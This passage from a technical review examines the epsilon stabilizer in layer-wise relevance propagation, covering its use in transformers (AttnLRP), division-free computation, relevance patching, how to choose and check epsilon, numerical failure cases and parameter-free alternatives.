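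The measurements above don't test this part of the recipe. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule or LRP-0 in those layers. The 2023 comparison of attribution methods varied $\gamma$ jointly in all convolutions after the first, so its results suggest that the epsilon rule alone is not enough for the whole stack, but they don't show whether it works well in the upper half. The cat-and-dog example is a reason for caution, because a filtering epsilon disturbs the cancellation between mixed neurons in convolutions too.

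Bermúdez Schettino visually compared heatmaps of one picture, the castle from Montavon's tutorial, at different values of epsilon. Larger values removed some noise, most visibly on a lamp post at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the differences were mostly negligible. Using the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule at the pixel layer improved the heatmap much more clearly. The thesis also describes a recipe that uses no epsilon in the middle of the network, which is simpler because it has one kind of parameter to set instead of two. It starts with $\gamma = 0.5$ near the pixels and lowers it to 0.25, then 0.1, and finally 0 in layers 25 to 31, which is LRP-0. This recipe also moves from a rule that favors positive contributions near the pixels to one that follows the gradient near the output.

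## Using the rule in transformers and other networks without ReLU

With ReLU, pre-activations near zero cause the epsilon rule little trouble, because inactive neurons have no relevance and an active neuron's relevance under LRP-0 shrinks along with its pre-activation. Transformers usually have smoother activation functions. A common one is GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) both give negative activations for negative pre-activations, so neurons on both sides of zero have relevance, and the stabilizer must have the same sign as the pre-activation. Whether a neuron can have a large relevance and a pre-activation near zero depends on the activation function and on the rules in the layers above.

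### Output divided by input

Ancona and colleagues proved a general form of the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times input. The relevance of an input is still its value times a derivative, but the derivative comes from an altered chain rule. Each activation function $g$ contributes its output divided by its input instead of its slope. With $c_j = R_j / a_j$ as before,

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\, c_j, \qquad R_i = a_i c_i.$$

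The proof assumes a negligible stabilizer. With a larger one, the denominator becomes $z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)$. For ReLU the ratio equals the slope, but for other functions the two can differ a lot:

| Function | Pre-activation | Output | Output divided by input | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 2 | 0.964 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |

At a pre-activation of 2, tanh is nearly flat, so gradient times input gives the neuron almost no weight. LRP-0 instead uses the ratio of the neuron's output to its pre-activation. This ratio is the average slope of tanh between 0 and 2, which is almost seven times the gradient at 2. But in a dense tanh network for handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input matched the effects of removing single pixels more closely than LRP-0 did, perhaps because removing one pixel barely changes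 most pre-activations.

For GELU, LRP-0 and gradient times input can even give scores with opposite signs. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −4, no bias and an output weight of 2. Its activation is −0.16 and its relevance is −0.32. LRP-0 gives the two inputs 0.95 and −1.27, while gradient times input gives them −0.50 and 0.67. Removing the first input raises the output by 0.32, and removing the second raises it by 6.31. By this test both inputs should have negative scores, but LRP-0 gives a negative score only to the second and gradient times input only to the first.

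As the pre-activation approaches zero, the ratio of activation to pre-activation approaches 1 for tanh and one half for GELU. A small denominator alone therefore does not make the ratio grow without bound for either function, as it does for the sigmoid.

The stabilizer's sign still matters for tanh and GELU. The TensorFlow code that Ancona and colleagues published omits the sign, so the ratio can become very large when a pre-activation is close to $-\varepsilon$. Raising epsilon to filter an explanation makes this bug far more frequent. If tanh pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the ratio in this code exceeds 10 in magnitude for about one neuron in 12 million at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and about one in 1,200 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

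### Rules for attention and normalization

A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In an attention layer, linear layers turn each token's activations into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. Feed-forward blocks (small dense networks) and normalization layers, which rescale the activations, sit between the attention layers.

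*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) uses the epsilon rule in all the linear layers of language models. Its $\varepsilon$ is a numerical epsilon, far smaller than the layer's outputs, and absorbs a negligible amount of relevance. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as GELU, and this treatment is equivalent to the output-over-input form.

The weighted sum needs another rule because both the attention weights and the values depend on the input. Applying the epsilon rule once to the weights and once to the values would count the relevance twice. AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule to divide the relevance among the products, then splits each product's share equally between its two factors. For one output number $o = \sum_i A_i v_i$, with weights $A_i$ and values $v_i$, both factors receive

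$$R_{A_i} = R_{v_i} = \frac{A_i v_i}{2o + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(o)}\, R_o.$$

If two attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, their values are 2 and −4, and the output has a relevance of 1, then the weight-value products are 1.5 and −1 and the output is 0.5. With a negligible epsilon, the products receive relevances of 3 and −2. Each product's relevance is split equally between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and value get −1 each. The same method applies to the query-key product.

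For the softmax, AttnLRP uses plain gradient times input. If $x_i$ is a score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_{s_i}$ the relevance of that weight, then

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big).$$

Scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights in the example. The first score receives a relevance of $1.10 \cdot (1.5 - 0.75 \cdot 0.5) \approx 1.24$ and the second receives 0. The weights had a total relevance of 0.5, so this step doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax with all-zero scores still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$. They treat that part of the output like a bias, which can absorb or add relevance.

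Gradient times input would fail in a normalization layer. Multiplying all the inputs by the same number hardly changes the normalized output, so the products of gradients and inputs add up to almost zero. The layer adds its own small constant, also written $\varepsilon$, to the variance before taking the square root. With a variance of 1 and a constant of $10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the relevance would get through. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a fixed number and passes the relevance through unchanged. The normalization constant is part of the network and isn't meant for adjusting explanations.

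### Language models and vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested the explanations by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, so a higher score means the ranking better predicts the model's behavior. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends no relevance to queries or keys.

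| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The language model was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was wider on Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes tokens through different expert blocks. When the model answered questions about a text, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP.

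The epsilon rule gave noisy maps in the vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the gamma rule in its convolutional and linear feed-forward layers outside the attention module. Switching from epsilon to gamma more than doubled the score of CP-LRP, and moving from there to AttnLRP added only 0.13. The gamma parameter needs tuning for each model and dataset. Achtibat and colleagues didn't see this noise in language models and suggest the reason may be that text is discrete, but they didn't test that explanation. The comparison also doesn't show whether a filtering epsilon would have reduced the noise in the vision transformer.

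AttnLRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons as well as input tokens. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons that helped complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of these neurons responded to sentences about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears among the treats of a candy store. The example confirms that these neurons can influence the output, but many neurons with little relevance might also do so if strongly amplified.

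### Relevance on a zero activation

The softmax rule gives a score of zero no relevance. Without this property, the layers below can receive very large relevance values. If a program passed relevance straight through the softmax, the second score in the example above would receive −1 although its value is 0. If this score is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −1, the epsilon rule then divides by $0 + \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the products receive −1 million and 1 million.

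Achtibat and colleagues saw this kind of explosion when a language model answered a question about a 1922 expedition to Mount Everest. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevance values stayed between −4 and 4. When they passed relevance straight through the softmax, or spread its bias-like part equally over the scores, the values ranged from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

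Without the stabilizer, the division here would be undefined, but the stabilizer can't make the explanation meaningful. An epsilon ten times smaller makes the messages in the example ten times larger, while $\varepsilon = 1$ shrinks them to −1 and 1. These values look ordinary, so the large epsilon would hide the mistake in the softmax rule without correcting it.

### Computing the rule without division

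Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, argue for leaving the explicit stabilizer out of linear layers altogether. The equivalence with gradient times input that holds for whole ReLU networks also holds for any single linear layer. If $d_j$ is the derivative that backpropagation delivers for the pre-activation $z_j$, and the neuron's relevance is $R_j = z_j d_j$, then gradient times input gives

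$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} d_j = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

which is the epsilon rule at $\varepsilon = 0$. The fraction on the right only shows that the two are equal, and the program computes the middle expression. In the four-step computation for a single layer, the second step divides relevance by the stabilized sum to get $s_j$. Backpropagation supplies that number directly, as $d_j$.

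The other layers need small changes to the forward pass. Their outputs stay the same, but certain factors are marked as constants for automatic differentiation. These are $\Phi(z)$ in GELU and the divisor in normalization. In a product of two activations, treating half of the product as a constant halves both derivatives, which yields the equal split of AttnLRP. The softmax needs no change. One backward pass then gives the relevance of every neuron as its activation times its derivative.

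Arras and colleagues object to an explicit epsilon because its value is somewhat arbitrary and it dampens relevance most where the denominator is smallest. Both points are correct, but how much they matter depends on epsilon's size. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a neuron loses more than 1% of its relevance to the stabilizer only if the absolute value of its pre-activation is below about $10^{-4}$. If pre-activations are standard normal, about 8 neurons in 100,000 lose that much. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about two thirds of them do, and the losses compound from layer to layer.

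Their experiments tested explanations of subject-verb agreement on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences for each model, all with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys near the door are". They explained the difference between the logits of the predicted verb form and the opposite form, and checked whether the relevance fell on the subject.

The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which part of the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. LRP here treats attention weights as constants. ALTI-Logit is a competing method that traces contributions through attention layers but not through feed-forward blocks.

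| Model | Random | Gradient × input | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 8% | 29% | 69% | 78% | not tested |
| BERT large | 8% | 21% | 56% | 64% | not tested |
| GPT-2 small | 28% | 26% | 74% | 71% | 87% |
| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 32% | 82% | 78% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 37% | 69% | 88% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 38% | 75% | 89% | 61% |

Plain gradient times input did little better than chance on GPT-2, although it treats linear layers exactly as LRP does at $\varepsilon = 0$. The large gains from LRP and AttnLRP must therefore come from how they handle activation functions, normalization and attention. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the best method differs between model families. They never varied epsilon, so their results show that explanations can work well without a stabilizer, but not that adding one would make them worse.

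The division-free program also ran AttnLRP faster than an existing library that computes relevance explicitly, taking roughly half the time on BERT base and running about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. These timings cover the whole implementation, so the missing divisions may account for little of the gain.

### Reasons to keep a stabilizer

A filtering epsilon is meant to produce the damping that Arras and colleagues criticize, and the division-free method can include such an epsilon. Multiplying each derivative $d_j$ by $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ during the backward pass gives the epsilon rule exactly, with a denominator that never falls below $\varepsilon$. Bassi and colleagues used an attenuated step for ReLU, and this factor extends it to pre-activations of either sign.

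Some rules also require division. Gradient times input can't reproduce the flat rule because it always gives an inactive neuron zero relevance. The sigmoid still needs protection when its input is near zero if its output-over-input ratio enters the backward pass. Programs that compute relevance layer by layer, as many LRP libraries do, must handle zero divided by zero safely, and low-precision arithmetic makes exact zeros more common. A tiny signed epsilon is an easy precaution in such programs, provided no rule has assigned relevance to a zero activation.

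### Finding circuits with relevance patching

Researchers also use these rules to find circuits, the groups of components inside a model that produce a particular behavior. The standard test, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. Testing every component this way takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient.

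*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in that estimate with LRP's factor $c_j$, the relevance of a component divided by its activation. This method, relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The division-free computation is especially useful here because it produces $c_j$ directly. Computing relevance first would require dividing by the activation afterward, with a second stabilizer for that step.

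One test of relevance patching used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with gradients to 0.956 with relevance patching. On Qwen2-7B it rose only from 0.471 to 0.622. The correlation for attention outputs improved less in most models, and in GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962.

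A second experiment tested subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Relevance patching found circuits that reproduced the model's behavior about as well as those found by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs and needed ten steps for each estimate.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the epsilon rule as an option for linear layers, for sparser or less noisy results, but they used LRP-0 in every model and so did not test the effect of a positive epsilon. As in the agreement benchmark, the improvement over gradients came from the rules for nonlinear layers.

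A filtering epsilon may well harm this application, because the filter depends only on pre-activations from the first prompt. Suppose a component feeds a linear neuron whose pre-activation is 0.01 on the first prompt and would become 2 after patching. If the neuron's output weight is 1, patching changes the output by 1.99, and LRP-0 predicts exactly that. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the layer that computes the neuron, the prediction falls to 0.18, so the rule would suppress a neuron that matters on the second prompt.

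## Setting the value of epsilon and checking the result

No value of epsilon suits every network. The user first has to decide whether epsilon should only prevent division by zero or also filter the map. Almost any tiny number is enough to prevent division by zero. Filtering requires a value that fits the sizes of the network's pre-activations, so the user needs to measure those sizes, try several values and check how each one changes the map.

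### Values in use and software defaults

By default, most software uses epsilon only for numerical stability. The default value is $10^{-6}$ in Zennit, tdhook and the Julia package documented in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*. According to Zennit's documentation, people sometimes use higher values, so epsilon isn't always just a stabilizer.

The R package innsight has a much larger default of 0.01, according to its source file *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*. Without a bias, a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 loses half of its relevance at innsight's default and 0.01% at Zennit's. Two people who report "the epsilon rule with default settings" may therefore get different maps. According to *LRP*, the documentation page for Captum, another PyTorch library, each layer without an assigned rule gets a default rule for its type. The page doesn't give the value of epsilon, so Captum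 users need to look it up in the code before reporting it.

A package can also apply its default epsilon to more layers than it should. Anders and colleagues note that many packages offer only LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, in which case one epsilon applies to the whole network.

The table compares these defaults with values from published work. RMS stands for the root mean square of a layer's pre-activations.

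| Where | Epsilon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 tutorial, every layer | $10^{-9}$ | Numerical |
| VGG-16 tutorial, modules 17–30 | 0.25 × RMS | Filtering |
| CLEVR-XAI | 0.001 | Numerical |
| ISNet training | 0.01 | Filtering, because the networks are deep |
| Lorenz-63 forecasts | 0.1 | Filtering |
| Defaults in Zennit, tdhook and the Julia package | $10^{-6}$ | Numerical |
| Default in innsight | 0.01 | Depends on the network |

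The purposes in the last column assume pre-activations of ordinary size, around 1. In a network with much smaller pre-activations, 0.001 would also filter.

### Measuring the pre-activations

Fusing batch normalization layers into the neighboring layers changes the pre-activations, so it should be done before any measurement. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2023) gives the formulas. When normalization follows a convolution, the fused weights are the original weights multiplied by the channel's learned scale and divided by its standard deviation. A channel with a scale of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 has its weights multiplied by 0.05, so an epsilon chosen before fusing could be far too large afterward.

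Fusing has other benefits too. Pahde and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 with a composite that uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers and passes on only positive contributions in the convolutions. Fusing raised the share of relevance inside the labeled object's bounding box from 0.64 to 0.71.

The next step is to run a sample of images through the fused network and collect the absolute pre-activations of the neurons with nonzero relevance in each layer. In a hidden ReLU layer under LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, this excludes the inactive neurons.

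The percentiles of these sizes show what a given epsilon would do. For example, if the 10th percentile in a layer without biases is 0.3, then with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ a tenth of the neurons each lose more than half of their relevance. If epsilon is needed only for numerical stability, a thousandth of the 1st percentile is a safe choice, because 99% of the neurons then lose at most 0.1% each.

If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the tutorial's epsilon of 0.25 × RMS absorbs more than half of the relevance at about 20% of the neurons. An epsilon of 0.1 × RMS does so at about 8%.

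### Why a fixed value does not transfer

Two networks can compute the same function with pre-activations of very different sizes. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by 0.01 makes its activations 100 times smaller. Multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 compensates exactly, so the output is the same for every input.

The epsilon rule gives different results for the two networks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a neuron without a bias and with a pre-activation of 3 passes 97% of its relevance to its inputs. After the rescaling, its pre-activation is 0.03 and it passes on only 23%. A value of $\varepsilon$ copied from a paper can therefore just stabilize the division in one network but absorb most of the relevance in another.

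Setting epsilon to a multiple of the layer's RMS solves this problem when the whole layer is rescaled. If the RMS was 2 before the rescaling, 0.05 × RMS gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$ before it and 0.001 after it, and the neuron keeps 97% both times.

It doesn't help when only some neurons are rescaled. In the earlier two-input network, $h_1$ has a pre-activation of 3 and $h_2$ has one of 0.1. Multiplying $h_2$'s incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 again leaves the function unchanged. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 × RMS, the kept shares still change a great deal:

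| Version of the network | Pre-activation of $h_2$ | ε | Kept by $h_1$ | Kept by $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.53 | 85% | 16% |
| $h_2$ rescaled | 10 | 1.85 | 62% | 84% |

LRP-0 gives the same map for both versions because it depends only on the function. Using any epsilon as a filter assumes that a neuron with a small pre-activation matters less, which may not hold for the scales that training happened to produce.

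The RMS also has to be distinguished from the standard deviation, which subtracts the mean. The text of Montavon's tutorial sets epsilon in the digit network to a tenth of the standard deviation, but the code uses the RMS. For pre-activations with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the RMS is 2.24, so someone who followed the text would use an epsilon less than half as large as the one in the code.

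The same code pools the RMS over all 12 digits in the batch, so the explanation of one digit depends on the other 11. Suppose one image has an RMS of 1 in some layer and another has an RMS of 3. If the first image is explained alone, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.2 keeps 67% of its relevance. If the two are explained together, $\varepsilon = 0.22$ and the same neuron keeps 47%. Computing the RMS separately for each image avoids this. A Zennit developer proposed code that does so in the GitHub discussion *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*. Zennit's epsilon rule also accepts a custom function in place of a number.

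Inactive neurons can also distort the RMS. If 90% of a layer's pre-activations are −2 and the rest are 0.5, the RMS is 1.9, and an epsilon of 0.25 × RMS absorbs almost half of each active neuron's relevance. In such a layer, it is better to compute the RMS over the active neurons only.

### Sweeping over powers of ten

The user can then try epsilon values from 0.001 to 10 times the RMS, increasing by a factor of ten each time. Varying one group of layers at a time helps, since epsilon can affect dense and convolutional layers differently.

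The next table shows roughly what to expect if there are no biases, pre-activations are normally distributed around zero, and each active neuron's relevance is on average proportional to its activation.

| ε as a multiple of the RMS | Relevance kept by one layer | Kept after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00000002% |

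With a multiple of 0.01, epsilon acts almost only as a numerical stabilizer in a single layer, but it removes a noticeable amount of relevance over ten layers. Raising the multiple above 10 continues to shrink the relevance values but hardly changes the pattern of the map, so there is little reason to go higher.

Four measurements at each value show what epsilon does to the map.

**Relevance kept in each layer.** Comparing the sums above and below a layer is simple but can mislead, because positive and negative relevance cancel. In the earlier example of a wrong class, the total of two neurons rose from 1 to 2.3 although the stabilizer absorbed relevance from both. The following share avoids the cancellation:

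$$\frac{\sum_j |R_j| \cdot \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}}{\sum_j |R_j|}.$$

For the two neurons, the stabilizer absorbs 12% of the relevance. This figure excludes the effect of the biases, so it should be zero at $\varepsilon = 0$.

Rank correlation compares the order of the inputs in the filtered map with their order in a near-zero map, where epsilon is just large enough to prevent division by zero. A correlation close to 1 means that epsilon has mostly made the map paler. A low correlation means that epsilon has changed which inputs appear important. It doesn't show whether the new order is better, because the near-zero map can itself be full of gradient noise.

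**Deletion of the top-ranked inputs.** The user removes the highest-ranked parts of the image step by step and records how the class score falls. Pahde and colleagues blur regions of the image and average the drop over all steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ steps. If the score starts at 10 and falls to 7, 5 and 4, the result is $(0 + 3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5$. A higher value means that the map found inputs the network depends on. The way of removing inputs must stay the same throughout the sweep, because blurring and blackening can favor different maps.

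**Difference between class maps.** The user explains a second class for the same image and measures how similar the two maps are. Lower similarity is usually better. In a test by Pahde and colleagues on VGG-16, fully positive propagation scored 1.00, the worst possible result, because the map was the same whichever class they explained. The composite with the epsilon rule in the dense layers scored 0.54. They warn against relying on this score, however, because maps that focus on the same object naturally resemble each other. For another VGG-16 composite, fusing batch normalization raised the similarity from 0.59 to 0.66, but it also raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.65 to 0.77.

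When these measurements disagree, the deletion test should usually take priority, since it is the only one of the four that compares the map with the network's behavior. If no filtering value scores better on that test than the near-zero map, a numerical epsilon is the better choice. A user who wants a cleaner picture for presentation can still filter, but should say why. It is also sensible to choose epsilon on one set of images and confirm the result on another.

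A report of the epsilon setting should give the value, how it is scaled and the layers it applies to, as in "$\varepsilon$ = 0.25 × RMS, computed for each image, in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16; $10^{-6}$ elsewhere." It should also state whether the denominator includes the bias and whether epsilon takes the sign of the pre-activation.

### Failures and their signs

#### Isolated extreme pixels

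Some failures are easy to see in the heatmap. In the Zennit discussion, a user reported heatmaps for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with skip connections, in which all the visible relevance was in a few spots. The user traced the spots to small denominators and found that they depended on how the code stabilized the division.

The user had copied the tutorial's recipe for VGG-16 by module number. ResNet50 has more than 120 modules by the same count, so most of its convolutions got the rule meant for VGG-16's dense layers, LRP-0 with $\varepsilon = 0$. The copied stabilizer for modules 17 to 30 also lacked the sign term. The missing sign matters in a ResNet because each block adds the output of its last convolution to the skip connection before the ReLU, so a neuron in that convolution can have a negative output and still receive relevance. But the spots also appeared with other composites,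 so the copied recipe can't be the only cause.

Another participant identified a problem with the gamma rule. It enlarges positive weights, which pushes a negative pre-activation toward zero. For a neuron with contributions of 2 and −3, a pre-activation of −1 and a relevance of 1, setting $\gamma = 0.49$ gives a denominator of −0.02 and messages of −149 and 150. The participant proposed enlarging the negative contributions instead when the output is negative, which gives a denominator of −2.47 and messages of −0.81 and 1.81. In a small experiment, this kept the total relevance bounded and gave sensible heatmaps. Zennit now has a generalized gamma rule that also works with negative inputs.

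To find the faulty layer, the Zennit developer wrote a script that starts with a relevance of 1, switches off the biases in the LRP rules, and prints the range and sum of the relevance after every layer. The sum should stay near 1. A jump in the range shows where the division went wrong. On ResNet18, the default settings failed this check, and $\gamma = 4$ with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ did better. The developer concluded that Zennit could not offer a single fix for all networks.

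Raising epsilon until the spots disappear may only hide such an error. ResNet50 also has shortcuts that skip three of every four positions, and one participant warned that these shortcuts leave artifacts in the maps whichever composite is used.

#### Low-precision arithmetic

The tutorial's epsilon of $10^{-9}$ is safe in 32-bit arithmetic but rounds to zero in the common 16-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The program then runs without a stabilizer, so pre-activations of zero cause "not a number" values again.

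An epsilon of $10^{-6}$ does not round to zero in float16, but it can cause overflow. Dividing a relevance of 0.1 by it gives 100,000, which exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range but less precision. Near 1, its numbers are almost 0.008 apart, so adding $\varepsilon = 0.001$ to a pre-activation of 1 has no effect. Running the backward pass in 32-bit arithmetic avoids these problems, even if the forward pass uses 16 bits.

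#### Fading maps and misleading plots

If a map fades with depth, too many layers usually have a filtering epsilon. The total relevance then shrinks by a similar factor in each layer, as in the table of multiples above. In the worst case, the scores become too small for the number format and the map is blank.

Dividing by the largest score before plotting hides this loss, and a single extreme pixel then turns the rest of the map white. In the ResNet50 maps, different plot settings made nonzero relevance visible outside the bright spots. Printing the sum and the largest score beside each map reveals both problems.

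The Captum library can return a convergence delta, which is the difference between the sum of the scores and the model's output. According to its documentation, this difference is nonzero when epsilon absorbs relevance. The tdhook library has an optional check that stops the program when the relevance above and below a layer differs by more than about one part in a million. This check is useful for testing code with a numerical epsilon in layers without biases. A filtering epsilon will trigger it because such an epsilon is meant to absorb relevance, and biases will usually trigger it too.

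### What automated searches found

An automated search could in principle replace the manual sweep, but searches so far have revealed little about epsilon. Pahde and colleagues varied only the gamma rule. They divided a VGG-13 network into four groups of layers, tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each group, and ran every combination with and without fused batch normalization, for 2,592 runs in total.

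Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the epsilon rule. In the search, large values of $\gamma$ in the lowest convolutions improved faithfulness, localization and sparsity, which counts against using the epsilon rule there, but the size of epsilon stayed fixed. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) similarly reports that faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet images suffered in three newer networks when $\gamma$ was too low, but its curves also vary $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rather than epsilon.

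In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to tune a separate epsilon between 0 and 1 for each trainable layer of VGG-16. The algorithm draws 100 candidate settings, scores them on 64 images, and shifts the next population toward the better ones, for up to 300 rounds. The scores can measure faithfulness, sparseness or low sensitivity to small changes in the image. *EVO-LRP* also tunes the alpha-beta rule this way.

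| Measure | LRP-0 | Tuned epsilon rule | Tuned alpha-beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.086 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The tuned epsilon rule gave the sparsest maps. It was less sensitive to small changes than LRP-0, but also less faithful. The lower sensitivity is consistent with neurons switching more smoothly at larger epsilons. The maps looked similar whichever measure the search optimized, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the epsilon rule is inherently stable and leaves little room for tuning.

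The faithfulness result is hard to interpret. The search could use epsilon values close to zero, which would nearly reproduce LRP-0, so a successful search should have done at least as well as LRP-0. Either the search missed those settings or the two implementations differed in some other way, since the LRP-0 maps came from Captum. The scale of the scores is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but the alpha-beta rule scored 1.46.

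Their upper limit of 1 is also absolute rather than scaled to each layer. In a layer where typical pre-activations are around 10, an epsilon of 1 would absorb only about a tenth of a typical neuron's relevance. The maps could therefore be similar because the search never tried an epsilon large enough to filter strongly in some layers. Searching over multiples of each layer's RMS would test this.

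### A rule without parameters

Nyiri and Gibaru object to setting such parameters by hand at all. They argue that the right values and combinations of rules depend on the images, and that finding them takes an expert. Their alternative, relative LRP or R-LRP, replaces the pre-activation in the denominator with the number of inputs. In a dense layer with $N$ inputs, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j a_i w_{ij} R_j.$$

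In R-LRP, the denominator can't be close to zero, and the method has no parameters to tune. It doesn't conserve the total relevance, but Nyiri and Gibaru only use the relative sizes of the scores.

R-LRP has no epsilon to choose, and for a positive logit in a dense ReLU network it gives the same rescaled map as the epsilon rule with an extremely large epsilon. At that size, the epsilon rule's messages are practically $a_i w_{ij} R_j / \varepsilon$, which differ from R-LRP's only by a constant factor. In the original two-input network, R-LRP gives scores of 6.56 and 1.36. The second score is 0.21 times the first, which matches the epsilon rule's limit.

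Nyiri and Gibaru compared R-LRP with other rules by keeping only the inputs each rule ranked highest, setting the rest to zero and checking whether the network still recognized the image. With 15% of the inputs left, the network correctly classified 81% of photographs of cats and dogs using R-LRP's ranking and 62% using the best of the other rules. Guessing would give about 50%. R-LRP also did best with VGG-16 on 2,000 synthetic images from the ImageNet classes. The epsilon rule did worst in that test, with about 2.5% accuracy when a quarter of the pixels remained.

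With ResNet50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless $\varepsilon$ was above 1, and Nyiri and Gibaru judged the maps to be bad at those values. For that network, they therefore compared R-LRP only with the alpha-beta rule, and R-LRP again did better.

These results are fair grounds for criticizing a small epsilon used in every layer, but weaker grounds for criticizing a well-chosen one. The comparison on digits used epsilon values of 0.01 and 0.001 and applied each competing rule alone instead of in a composite. Nyiri and Gibaru also write the epsilon rule without the bias or the sign in the denominator. In ResNet50, neurons with negative outputs can have relevance, so the missing sign could itself make some denominators very small and contribute to the overflow.

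Setting epsilon as a multiple of the RMS partly answers the objection, because users then don't have to retune it when a whole layer or dataset has a different scale. They can also include a very large multiple in the sweep. If R-LRP's advantage comes from favoring strongly active neurons, this setting should do well on the same test, and users can then adopt it based on that result.

R-LRP also depends on arbitrary scales inside the network. Rescaling $h_2$ as before changes the ratio of the two R-LRP scores from 0.21 to −0.91, so the second input goes from weak support to strong opposition.

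R-LRP can still divide by small values in networks with skip connections. Before adding the scores from the skip connection to those from the rest of the block, it divides each set by its own sum to bring them to a common scale. That sum can be small because positive and negative scores can cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge skip connections as the exception to their claim that the method avoids dividing by small values.
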